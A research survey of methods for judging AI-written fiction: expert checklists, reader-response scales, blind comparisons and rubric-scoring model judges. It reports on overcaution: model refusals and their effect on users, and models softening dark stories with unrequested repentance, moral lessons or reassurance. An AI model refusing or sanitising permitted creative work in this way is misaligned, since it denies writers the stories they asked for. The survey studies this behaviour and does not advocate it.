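Votes can't prove that users disliked the refusal itself, because the prompts that models refuse are unusual. Kireyev came closer to isolating the effect of a refusal by comparing what users did after near-identical prompts, some of which the same model had refused and some of which it had answered. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and chat collection with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

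Rubric scores for refusals can also be inconsistent. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalised predictions, the lowest mark was meant for answers that refuse or miss the point. Yet 9.4% of 192 refusals averaged 2 or higher, especially those that recited related facts. Chatbot Arena's users also preferred longer refusals when a model refused on ethical grounds. A judge that gave some refusals more than the lowest mark would score the model in the worked example somewhat above 64.

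There is less evidence about softening. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance, where the model does some of what they wanted. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that users were more satisfied even with made-up answers than with refusals. A softened story is somewhat like both partial compliance and a made-up answer, so readers would probably prefer it to no story at all. Writers who have a particular ending in mind may be harder to satisfy. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) asked 22 creative writers how they felt about refusals, but the requests in that study were innocuous.

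## Expert checklists: the Torrance Test of Creative Writing

Expert judges are probably the most likely to notice when a model has softened a dark story. But the TTCW scores a story only by their answers to 14 yes/no questions, so softening lowers the score only if it makes a judge answer "no" to one of them.

### From 126 suggestions to 14 questions

The test takes its structure from the psychologist E. Paul Torrance's tests of creative thinking, which date from 1966. A person taking them might list unusual uses for an object. Scorers look at how many ideas the person has (fluency), how many different kinds (flexibility), how unusual the ideas are (originality) and how detailed they are (elaboration). Chakrabarty and colleagues kept these four headings but applied them to finished stories.

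To work out what the headings should mean for fiction, the researchers recruited eight experts: three university teachers of writing, three MFA students, a writer of young-adult fiction and a screenwriter. Each had 20 minutes to suggest up to five measures per heading, and then refined them using a very short *New Yorker* story as an example. Three of the researchers sorted the resulting 126 suggestions into 14 groups and picked the best-worded one in each. GPT-4 rephrased any that weren't already questions.

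The panel had only eight experts, and one of them, a lecturer, contributed to at least ten of the 14 questions. He was the only source for the question about endings. Six of the eight suggested something about character development, but just two, including him, wanted writers to inhabit unlikeable characters. A panel with different tastes might have added a question about moral ambiguity or left out the one about unlikeable characters.

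Judges also read an explanation of each question before answering it. GPT-4 drafted the explanations and three experts corrected them. The explanations sometimes go further than the questions, which matters for dark stories.

### The 48 stories and their scores

The researchers chose 12 *New Yorker* stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words, by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 "New Yorker-style" stories from one-sentence plot summaries of the originals. The models' first attempts tended to be 20–50% too short, so the researchers had them rewrite each story, up to 20 times, until it was within 200 words of the original's length.

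Ten new experts judged the stories: four university teachers of writing, two literary agents and four writers with MFAs. For each plot they judged, the experts received the four stories in random order, without the authors' names. They answered the 14 questions about each story and gave a reason for every answer, then ranked the four stories and guessed who or what had written them. Three experts judged each set of four, giving 2,016 answers.

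| Heading | Test | *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Understandability and Coherence | 91.7% | 22.2% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 0.27 |
| Fluency | Narrative Pacing | 94.4% | 8.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% | 0.39 |
| Fluency | Scene vs Exposition | 91.7% | 8.3% | 50.0% | 58.3% | 0.27 |
| Fluency | Literary Devices and Language Proficiency | 88.9% | 5.6% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.37 |
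| Fluency | Narrative Ending | 91.7% | 8.3% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 0.48 |
| Flexibility | Emotional Flexibility | 91.7% | 16.7% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 0.32 |
| Flexibility | Perspective and Voice Flexibility | 72.2% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 19.4% | 0.44 |
| Flexibility | Structural Flexibility (surprising but fitting turns) | 88.9% | 11.1% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 0.39 |
| Originality | Originality in Form | 63.9% | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.41 |
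| Originality | Originality in Thought (no clichés) | 91.7% | 2.8% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 0.40 |
| Originality | Originality in Theme and Content | 75.0% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 11.1% | 0.66 |
| Elaboration | World Building and Setting | 94.4% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 58.3% | 0.33 |
| Elaboration | Character Development | 61.1% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.31 |
| Elaboration | Rhetorical Complexity (subtext) | 88.9% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 0.66 |
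| | **Average** | **84.7%** | **8.7%** | **27.9%** | **30.0%** | **0.41** |

All three models are long obsolete, so their pass rates are only of historical interest, and there is little newer evidence. In *NarrativeLoom*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) had professional writing experts use the Torrance headings to judge stories from a study of 50 participants. The study compared stories written with an ordinary chatbot to stories written with NarrativeLoom, a tool in which ten AI personas each propose the next step of the plot and the user picks one. The experts rated the NarrativeLoom stories significantly higher under all four headings. But people chose and edited the material, so the ratings don't show how a current model would do on its own.

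The human figures are less dated. *New Yorker* stories passed an average of 11.9 of the 14 tests, so even a strong published story usually fails a couple. *The New Yorker* is also a demanding comparison. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists the lack of ordinary or mid-level human writing among the study's limitations, and says that the highly literary human texts may overstate the gap between people and machines.

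The judges agreed more on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69) than on which ones. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, cites the moderate kappas as a reminder that people don't always agree on creative quality. The question about subtext, which would capture much of a story's moral ambiguity, has one of the two highest kappas, at 0.66.

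The gap between *The New Yorker* and the models could account for nearly all of that agreement. If the judges had answered "yes" at random at the rates in the table (88.9% of the time for *New Yorker* stories and 2.8–11.1% for the models' stories), any two of them would have matched on about 86% of the stories. Because only 27% of all the answers were "yes", chance agreement is about 60.5%, and kappa would be (0.86 − 0.605) / (1 − 0.605), or 0.65.

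So the judges clearly agreed that the *New Yorker* stories had subtext and the models' stories mostly didn't, but the kappa is no evidence that they would agree on which of two machine-written stories had more. The same calculation gives 0.43 for Originality in Theme and Content and 0.31 for Perspective and Voice Flexibility. The actual figures are well above these, at 0.66 and 0.44, so on those two questions the judges did agree about individual stories.

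### Darkness in the 14 questions

Perspective and Voice Flexibility is the only test that mentions characters a reader might dislike. The judge decides whether the story offers diverse perspectives and whether those of any unlikeable characters are "presented convincingly and accurately". The explanation helps dark fiction by describing a good writer as someone who can enter the minds of morally ambiguous or even repugnant people, and by adding that this doesn't mean endorsing them.

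The second half of the question applies only if the story has unlikeable characters, so a story about several pleasant people with different outlooks can pass. The judge also gives one answer to both halves, so a "no" doesn't show which half the story failed. The models' pass rates of 8.3–19.4% therefore don't measure how well they wrote unlikeable characters. Judges often complained that the narrator's viewpoint dominated and the other characters didn't seem like full human beings, which can happen in a story where everyone is nice.

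The question can even count against a dark story. If the treacherous brother narrates and never doubts himself, the reader gets his unlikeable perspective in full but no other. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the test may disadvantage stories with a single viewpoint. One of their judges, a professor of creative writing, said that some excellent stories failed individual tests, often those for multiple points of view and innovative form.

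Other explanations also bear on darkness:

- **Narrative Ending:** a strong ending gives closure and ties up the central conflicts.
- **Character Development:** complex characters change over time and learn from their experiences.
- **Emotional Flexibility:** the writing portrays a broad and realistic range of emotions, which could count against a story with no grief or anger in it.
- **Structural Flexibility:** a twist shouldn't be there just for shock value.
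- **Originality in Theme and Content:** a good story may challenge beliefs or provide comfort, so a comforting one isn't at a disadvantage.

One version of the brother story ends with the confession, and the other ends with the man sitting down to dinner in the house his betrayal paid for. A judge who followed the explanations closely could prefer the confession on three tests, because it settles the conflict between the brothers, shows that the man has learned something, and gives the wronged brother a say. The dinner might do better on subtext, since the man's silence about his brother leaves a lot for the reader to work out. There is some reason, then, to suspect that the checklist rewards the milder version, but the study includes no expert scores for a matched pair like this that could confirm it.

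The judges also wouldn't know that the man was supposed to get away with it. None of the 14 questions is about whether a story follows its prompt, and the researchers didn't tell the judges how they produced the sets of stories. A softened story can lose marks for being trite or predictable, but not for departing from its prompt.

A judge could reasonably pass a story with no darkness at all on all 14 tests, if the prose were good enough. For example, two elderly neighbours might share a vegetable plot and communicate through notes pinned to the shed door. The story consists entirely of these notes, which meets the test for form, and the gaps between them control the pacing. The two voices are distinct, and neither is unlikeable. The neighbours write about slugs and never mention that they are falling in love, which is the subtext. Late in the story, we learn that one of them can barely write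 and has been dictating to her grandson, which is surprising but fits the odd spellings in the earlier notes.

That would be a fair result, because the story doesn't need cruelty or despair. But a story that does need them could get the same 14 answers. Even if it failed one test for being too mild, it would lose only a fourteenth of the marks, or 7.1 percentage points, and still score 92.9%, well above the *New Yorker* average. A loss of that size would matter mostly between close competitors. Claude 1.3, for example, beat GPT-4 by only 2.1 points.

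### The judges' written reasons

The reasons the judges wrote beside their answers are better evidence of what they disliked. GPT-4 sorted these into recurring themes, and three of the researchers checked the results. Judges failed stories on their endings for reasons including "overly moralistic conclusions", "unrealistic happy endings" and forced statements of the theme. On subtext, they faulted blunt symbolism and definitive endings, and praised ambiguous endings and stories that left questions open rather than delivering a single message. The judges raised the objections to moralising and happy endings without being asked about either, and fitted them under the test's existing questions.

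One of the plots shows how this could work. In "Barbara, Detroit, 1966", a man shoots a rabbi in a synagogue and then turns the gun on himself, while a heavily pregnant woman tries to reach him through the fleeing crowd. In GPT-3.5's version, Barbara later uses her experience to "bridge divides" and "heal wounds". An expert objected to those phrases under the question about clichés, but did not object to the uplift that gave rise to them.

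The judges didn't always follow the explanations, either. The explanation for endings favours closure, but the judges cited endings that left room for interpretation as a reason to pass a story. They also cited loose threads as a reason to fail one, so presumably they could tell an ending left open on purpose from one where the writer had lost track of the plot.

This suggests that experts mark down some stories for being too nice. How much this lowers their scores is unclear, because Chakrabarty and colleagues list the themes without counting them. The judges also complained of meaningless metaphors, characters who vanished after half a paragraph and characters who contradicted their earlier behaviour. One judge said the AI rarely ended a story well and kept widening its scope until talk of the characters' legacy and the world at large replaced the characters themselves. A judge might have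 answered "no" for a story with all these problems even without a moralistic ending.

*Fabula* describes newer models' apparent writing skills as improving, so they may make fewer such mistakes. That makes the judge's decision harder. If a story is fluent and coherent and its only flaw is that the betrayer repents, the judge has to decide whether the repentance is enough for a "no". The 2023 answers can't settle this, but they could help. The researchers released all 2,016 with the judges' reasons, so someone could find the stories whose endings judges called moralistic or too happy and check how often they still passed.

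The researchers also asked the judges afterwards whether the test lacked anything important. Two named consistency of voice and diction. None of the five replies in the paper mentions darkness or moral ambiguity. The judges may have thought that subtext and character covered these, or not have thought of them after hours of answering questions about something else.

### Cost, bias and later versions

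Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the TTCW may reflect Western literary tastes, because the panel behind its questions was narrow, with a background in "highbrow" literary fiction. They also point out that the test's preference for closure conflicts with plays in the tradition of Bertolt Brecht, which deliberately deny the audience an emotional release. These biases may partly cancel out, since a taste for highbrow fiction probably favours ambiguity and a preference for closure works against it.

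The test is also expensive. Each reading of a story costs about $20 and takes an expert roughly half an hour, so having three experts judge each of the 48 stories came to $2,880. A leaderboard that ranked 20 models on 32 prompts, with three experts per story, would need 1,920 readings, or about $38,400 and 960 hours of work. It would have to pay for more readings as new models came out. This partly explains why expert scores for current models are so scarce, and why developers would like language models to do the judging, even though the answers from the three models in the original study barely correlated with the experts'.

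Researchers who reuse the test often change it, and the changes affect the one question about unlikeable characters. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for short literary texts in Persian, drops the Flexibility heading, which contains that question, because earlier studies had found flexibility and fluency to be highly correlated. But the two studies it cites date from 2019 and 2022, before the TTCW existed, so they can't have shown that a question about unlikeable characters duplicates one about pacing. *CreativityPrism* (2025) has an LLM answer the questions, and keeps only those with a kappa of at least 0.4 on which the LLM also passed a separate check. Six of the 14 questions meet the kappa threshold, including the ones about endings, perspective and subtext, so selecting for agreement needn't remove the questions most relevant to darkness.

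In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), independent participants rated 427 stories written by people and AI, and the main measure was a single rating of overall creativity rather than the TTCW. The paper's reasoning was that the TTCW suits expert raters and professionally edited stories of about 1,000 words or more, and that several of its tests assume material that shorter stories don't contain. A single rating doesn't show whether moral difficulty counted in a story's favour.

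### Scoring the reader's response

Machine-written fiction did much better on the Psychological Depth Scale. Harel-Canada and colleagues wanted informed readers who were not professionals, so they chose five undergraduates in English and psychology from 47 applicants. The students rated 97 stories of about 450 words each, written by GPT-4, four smaller models and users of a Reddit forum for story prompts, all from premises posted on that forum. The researchers sorted the human stories into three levels by the number of votes they had received.

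| Average rating (1 to 5) | GPT-4 | Top-voted Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.89 | 3.60 |
| Empathy | 3.68 | 2.95 |
| Engagement | 3.94 | 3.90 |
| Emotion provocation | 3.53 | 3.65 |
| Narrative complexity | 3.80 | 2.95 |

Only the differences in empathy and narrative complexity were statistically significant. The human sample also seems small. Every average for the top-voted stories is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests that there were only four stories, with five ratings each.

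Both studies included GPT-4, which passed only 27.9% of the TTCW's tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Their stories were a third as long. If a story was the wrong length, they had the model write a new one, whereas the TTCW researchers had models repeatedly lengthen the same story. Their premises were also richer than a one-sentence plot, and their prompts asked for depth. One prompt began by telling the model it was a seasoned writer who had won awards for emotionally rich stories.

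The choice of human writers for comparison matters at least as much. GPT-4 may well have written better than popular Reddit users and worse than Annie Ernaux, in which case the two studies don't conflict. The readers also differed. The students spent an average of 7.8 hours rating, or just under five minutes per story, and four of the five said they got tired. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 (another chance-corrected measure, on which 1 is full agreement). This figure isn't directly comparable with the TTCW's 0.41, because the students gave ratings from 1 to 5 after a practice session, while the experts gave yes/no answers.

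On this scale, the empathy rating is the one most likely to favour a mild story. The students were instructed to consider whether they could empathise with the characters and situations, which most readers would probably find easier with a man who lies awake and confesses than with one who enjoys his dinner. The instructions for narrative complexity are more neutral. They mention conflicts with "partial or complete resolutions", so a quarrel that is never fully settled needn't lose marks.

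The ratings of individual stories don't show a simple preference for comfort. The highest-rated story, by GPT-4, averaged 4.4 despite its hopeless ending. A dead man arrives in what looks like paradise and learns that it is hell, where everyone must forever regret what they can no longer put right. A demon does, however, explain the point of the story at some length. One of the best-rated human stories, at 4.2, ends with a depressed man and his depressed dog running happily across a park. It scored higher than GPT-4's story on emotion (4.6 against 4.0), and the two tied on empathy.

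The students did object to neat morals, but mostly in a separate part of the form, where they explained whether they thought a person or a machine had written the story. Some cited a lesson at the end as a sign of a machine. Such comments appeared for 28% of the stories by Llama-2-13B, one of the smaller models, 6% of GPT-4's and none of the human ones. None of the five ratings is about lessons, so a student who found one irritating could only lower the score for authenticity or engagement, or leave the scores unchanged.

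## Blind comparisons by trained writers and other readers

Pairwise comparisons of stories are usually blind, meaning researchers don't tell readers who or what wrote either text. Readers can raise objections that a checklist wouldn't cover, but the results depend heavily on which stories the researchers pair.

### What a vote can reveal

Researchers often turn such votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each text has a score, and the chance that a reader prefers text A to text B is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores:

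P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring text has a 73% chance when the gap is 1 and an 88% chance when it is 2.

Suppose a story's score has just two parts, its craft and its darkness, with a weight *w* for how much readers value darkness:

score = craft + *w* × darkness

The weight is positive if readers like darkness, negative if they dislike it, and zero if they don't care. The gap between two stories is then

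gap = (craft of A − craft of B) + *w* × (darkness of A − darkness of B)

If neither story has any darkness, the second term is zero whatever *w* is. With craft of 1.2 against 0.7, the gap is 0.5 and story A wins 62% of the time, whether readers love dark fiction or can't stand it. More votes would make the 62% estimate more precise but would give no information about *w*, so a pairwise test can't detect that both stories lack darkness. The term also cancels if both stories are equally dark.

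Now make the less well-crafted story dark, with a darkness of 1, and leave the other as it was.

| Readers' weight on darkness | Better-crafted story wins when both are mild | Better-crafted story wins when only its rival is dark |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (they dislike it) | 62% | 82% |
| 0 (they don't care) | 62% | 62% |
| +1 (they like it) | 62% | 38% |

The last column distinguishes the three kinds of reader only if the researcher already knows the craft scores. Without them, a researcher who saw the dark story win 62% of its votes couldn't tell whether readers liked the darkness or just thought the story was better written.

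Two versions of the brother story, equally well written and different only in the last scene, would solve that problem. Because the craft would be equal, the gap between the versions would be *w*. If 60 of 100 readers chose the version where the man enjoys his dinner, *w* would be the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. That would still be weak evidence, because 100 coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 6% of the time.

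An even split would be ambiguous too. Suppose half the readers have a weight of +1 and the other half −1. The first group picks the unpunished betrayal 73% of the time and the second group 27%, so together they pick it 50% of the time. The researcher would report that readers are indifferent to how the story ends, even though every reader has a preference. Training reward models on pooled votes has the same problem.

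### Twenty-eight writers and fifty authors

The most detailed evidence on how trained writers vote comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis. They paid 28 writers from leading MFA programmes in the United States to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Cormac McCarthy and Shirley Jackson. Three writers imitated each author, and each passage was up to 450 words long and earned its writer $75.

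GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long since replaced by newer models, wrote 50 passages each from the same instructions as the writers. The instructions included 20 samples of work by the author to be imitated, a description of that author's style, and a detailed account of what happens in one of the author's real passages. Writers and models therefore had to narrate the same events in the same author's style.

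The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into pieces of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each piece. They then trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, leaving out the passages that the human writers had imitated. The median cost was $81 per author.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online in the US and the UK. They compared one human passage with one machine passage at a time. In one task they chose the better-written passage, and in another they chose the one closer to the author's style, with the original passage alongside. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, for a total of 10,920 judgments.

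In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the machine's text, and one below 1 means they favoured the human's. The shares for the fine-tuned models are the paper's estimates, and those for the prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Share choosing the machine's text | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | Share choosing the machine's text |
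|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | about 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | about 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | about 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | about 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look bigger than they are. They divide the odds of choosing the machine's text by the odds of choosing the human's, which squares the ordinary odds. When experts choose the machine's text 74% of the time, the ordinary odds are 0.74 to 0.26, or 2.85 to 1, so the odds ratio is 2.85 squared, or 8.1. The paper describes a six- to eight-fold expert preference for human writing over the prompted models' writing, but the experts chose the human passage between two and a half and three times as often as the machine's, which is still a clear rejection.

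The reversal after fine-tuning is large for style but modest for quality. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' odds ratio on quality runs from 1.16 to 3.02, so the machine's true share could be anywhere from 52% to 63%. The estimate comes from 270 expert votes on only 30 machine passages, because each fine-tuned copy wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with all three human ones. The paper also reports that the machine did better than even on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but that figure combines experts and general readers, and 21 of the 24 people who judged each pair were general readers.

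Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. The paper has the same 28 writers, 50 authors and two conditions as the first study, so the two papers should count as one experiment. The 82.7% is higher than the 73% implied by the odds ratio on quality, perhaps because it counts which passage most of a pair's experts preferred, not individual votes.

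### What the experts were rejecting

The study offers more evidence that experts voted against the prompted models because of their machine-like style than because their passages were too mild. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, the more machine-like Pangram found a text, the less the experts liked it. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that relationship, and three features of style together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

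Most of the relationship is therefore unexplained, and mildness, which the analysis didn't measure, could be part of the remainder. The experts' votes on style and quality were more strongly correlated when the models were only prompted (0.64) than after fine-tuning (0.39). Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that experts who recognised the tell-tale style marked down the writing as a whole. If that's right, a prompted model could have written something as bleak as Cormac McCarthy's fiction and still lost because of its clichés.

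*When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it*, a University of Michigan interview about the study, also names over-explained emotions and unearned smoothness among the things that put the experts off. Over-explained emotion is at least related to moral ambiguity, because a narrator who tells the reader exactly how to feel about a betrayal has partly settled how to judge it.

The wording of the quality question neither helps nor hurts dark fiction. Readers were told to consider coherence, fluency and "effectiveness", meaning how well a text achieves its goals. A reader who thinks a passage about a murder should be frightening can vote on that basis under effectiveness, but a reader who only wants smooth sentences follows the instructions just as well.

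### What 450 words can show

Both passages in a pair follow the same account of events, so what happens in them should be about equally dark, and most of the darkness term in the Bradley-Terry model cancels. This is sensible in a study of style because it stops readers from simply voting for the more exciting plot. But the results can't show whether readers would reward a model for choosing a crueller turn of events, because no model was allowed to choose one. When a fine-tuned copy left out something from the account, the researchers had it try again, so a passage softened by omission wouldn't have reached the judges.

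An excerpt also stops before the consequences, so readers can't tell whether the story ends unhappily or lets a wrong go unpunished. If the brother story were cut to 450 words and ended with the man at dinner in his new house, readers wouldn't know whether he had got away with it, because his brother might be at the door on the next page.

A few hundred words are enough, however, to show a narrator's attitude to something terrible. One of the passages is the end of Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*. The narrator has recorded the news on 11 September 2001 and keeps rewatching a woman who leaps from the North Tower and looks like her lost friend Reva. She watches to soothe herself and finds the woman beautiful. Many readers will be uneasy about that, and Moshfegh does nothing to reassure them.

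Every version includes the fall, but some of the prompted models added reassurance. Gemini's narrator mourns "my dear Reva", feels "a gaping hole in my soul" and calls the footage a reminder of how fragile life is. GPT-4o's narrator doesn't cry, which is closer to the original, but she ends by declaring that Reva was "eternal" in the leap. The fine-tuned model's narrator says she wasn't hurt or sad and simply admired the woman. Claude's prompted version is an exception, because its narrator watches with "a sick surge of envy", which is as uncomfortable as anything in the original.

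A passage can keep all its violence and still lose its moral difficulty, and a blind comparison of short excerpts could in principle detect that. One example doesn't show how often this happens or whether it changed anyone's vote. To find out, someone would have to mark the pairs in which a narrator's attitude had been made more acceptable, then compare the votes.

GPT-4o's descriptions can also soften events. The paper's sample description is of a piece by Annie Ernaux that begins, "My father tried to kill my mother one Sunday in June". GPT-4o wrote that the father "attempted to harm the mother". If the training descriptions were often milder than the prose they described, fine-tuning would have taught the copies to write more harshly than they were asked to. That might have helped them with dark authors, but again this is only one example.

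### A voice that resisted imitation

Readers can judge risk more easily than outcomes in a short passage, because a risky voice shows in every sentence. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara's complaint that ChatGPT's voice is polite, predictable, inoffensive and upbeat, while great fiction is none of those things. They likewise call GPT-4o's prompted text "rather safe and somewhat polite". They attribute this to guardrails added after its initial training, although the experiment doesn't test that.

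Tony Tulathimutte, whose fiction is full of obscene jokes and internet slang, is probably the hardest author for a polite model to imitate. In the University of Michigan interview, he is the example of an author whose style the model still struggled with after fine-tuning. One explanation there is that he has written only two books, so there was little to train on. The other is that transgressive humour and abrupt changes of tone are hard to reproduce without making them "generic or sanitized".

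The paper itself gives less support to either explanation. Across the 30 authors, it found almost no relationship between the amount of training text and how often readers preferred the machine's passage. It also describes the fine-tuned copy's imitation of Tulathimutte as ribald and somewhat profane, and presents this as an impressive change from GPT-4o's usual manner. The copies beat the human writers on style for 29 of the 30 authors, so either Tulathimutte was the exception or the model "struggled" only in the sense that it won by a smaller margin.

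In both accounts, the ordinary, prompted version was too tame for him. The fine-tuned version was less tame, so the politeness looks like a default that further training can change. Fine-tuning also changed the rhythm, the vocabulary and the number of clichés, and any of these could have won the experts over, so we can't conclude that they preferred it for its profanity.

### Why readers disagree

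Experts and general readers judged the same pairs, so their disagreement about the prompted models must come from differences between the readers. General readers chose the machine's passage for quality about 57% of the time, and experts about 27%. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 people preferred the AI passages, which is close to the general readers' figure.

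Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the two groups' written reasons. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said a passage was easier to follow. They also mentioned emotional impact, but didn't analyse where it came from. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the passage's meaning. A passage with an unrepentant narrator whose motives stay obscure would probably lose votes from general readers because it is less clear, though experts might favour it for its voice.

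The general readers also disagreed with one another. Their kappa on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, barely above chance, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness or from pairs that were too close to call, although the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or had an AI write their reasons. Some may be real variation in taste. Because these readers agreed so little, their average of 57% isn't a good guide to what any one of them likes.

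*The Reader is the Metric* tries to explain such differences with data from five earlier studies, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. The researchers measured 17 features of every story, including sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary, range of topics and how positive the language was. For each reader, they took every pair of stories that the reader had rated differently and subtracted one story's features from the other's. They then trained a statistical model to predict the reader's preference from these differences and recorded which features helped most.

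The readers fell into two groups when sorted by those features. Surface-focused readers, mostly non-experts, responded mainly to sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability. Holistic readers, mostly experts, responded more to the range of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotional tone. The match between group and expertise is more convincing because the sorting didn't use any information about who was an expert.

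It has a serious weakness, however, which is visible when four of the five studies are set side by side. (The fifth used crowd workers as readers.)

| Human writers | Machine | Readers | Machine text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 68 business students | 57.59% |
| Writing students | 12 LLMs | 10 literature students | 22.95% |
| The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 6 critics | 13.12% |
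| *New Yorker* authors (the TTCW stories) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Critics and writers | 2.16% |

The readers become more expert from top to bottom, but the human writers also get better. None of the studies had experts and ordinary readers judge the same stories. The business students weren't asked to compare Pron with GPT-4, and they might have preferred Pron too. The two profiles could partly reflect what people were given to read, but the MFA study is better evidence that the readers themselves differ.

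The human stories that the experts favoured were less positive in tone, on average, than the machine stories, and their tone varied more. This is only indirect evidence about darkness, but it suggests that an expert reader might be more willing to vote for the unrepentant brother. Those stories were also less predictable and by much better writers, and the researchers point out that their data can't establish what caused the preferences. Nor does a feature's importance show whether it made readers like a text more or less. The researchers inferred that from the average features of the texts each group liked.

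Tone is also a poor measure of darkness. Software that measures how positive the language is would find many pleasant words in the opening of a dark story like "The Lottery", where the sun is shining and the flowers are in bloom. None of the 17 features covers moral ambiguity, and the researchers list narrative framing and ideological alignment among the things they left out.

The subtraction also cancels whatever two stories have in common, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The two versions of the brother story would be nearly identical in sentence length, readability and vocabulary, so a model of a reader who focuses on surface features would predict close to even odds of either being preferred. Actual business students might well have strong opinions about a man who robs his brother and enjoys his dinner, but this method would not detect them.

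### A disputed prize

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers in their experiment after revealing that a machine had written passages they preferred. Many said they could no longer reliably tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to question their expertise. Others decided that the value of writing lay in its process and intention, which a blind comparison is designed to hide. This doesn't prove that their votes were mistaken, because a reader can correctly judge a passage to be good while being wrong about who wrote it.

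The same problem arose publicly in a dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026), a team of readers and then a five-judge panel, chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty, cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. *Granta* published the five in May. Readers soon alleged that AI had written the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Pangram classified the story as entirely machine-written and flagged two other winners, one only in part.

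Nazir denied the allegation. He said that a health condition makes it hard for him to work at a desk, so he dictates almost everything to his phone (The Indian Express, *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’*, 2026). The Commonwealth Foundation, which awards the prize, interviewed all five winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June it said it was satisfied that they had not used AI to write the stories, and by the end of the month it had named Nazir the overall winner. *Granta* had meanwhile decided to stop publishing the prize's winners.

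The case therefore doesn't prove that a machine fooled a literary jury, since the body that looked at the drafts concluded the opposite. It does show that attentive readers came to conflicting conclusions about the same prose. Before the review, *Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, conceded that "perhaps we never will know", as ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026) reports. The Caine Prize for African Writing went through something similar that autumn. Its trustees opened a review in October after an article in *The Atlantic* and confirmed in November that the award stood, according to the prize's *Press* page.

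Detection software can't settle such arguments. In the MFA study, Pangram misclassified none of the 150 human passages, but with a sample that size its true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. Those passages also came from writers at American universities. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English, which would matter a good deal for a prize open to the whole Commonwealth. Pangram also missed 97% of the passages from fine-tuned models, so a story it classifies as human may still be machine-written.

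Whether a person or a machine wrote it, "The Serpent in the Grove" has a dark subject. In Kejera's summary, a man who lusts after another woman tries to kill his wife, fails, and has to live with the emotional consequences. The judges evidently didn't require a gentler story. ABP Live quotes one of them, Sharma Taylor, praising its precise language, lush imagery and "melodic voice", but the quoted praise doesn't mention the attempted murder or the story's moral view of the man. Such praise doesn't show whether the darkness helped the story win or the judges simply liked the prose.

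## Language models as judges with a scoring rubric

Language models are far cheaper judges than the TTCW's experts, who cost about $20 per story. A full EQ-Bench evaluation costs about $10 per model, according to a Japanese guide on Qiita, and covers 96 stories, three for each of the 32 prompts.

Unlike the TTCW, Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench also has two criteria that are explicitly about how light or dark a story is. But they carry little weight in a story's score, and almost none in the ranking that most people look at.

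### Twenty-two marks for one story

EQ-Bench publishes sample stories with the judge's marks. The judge reads the prompt and the story, writes a short analysis, and marks the story from 0 to 20 on each of 22 criteria. Nine of the criteria are faults, so lower marks on those are better.

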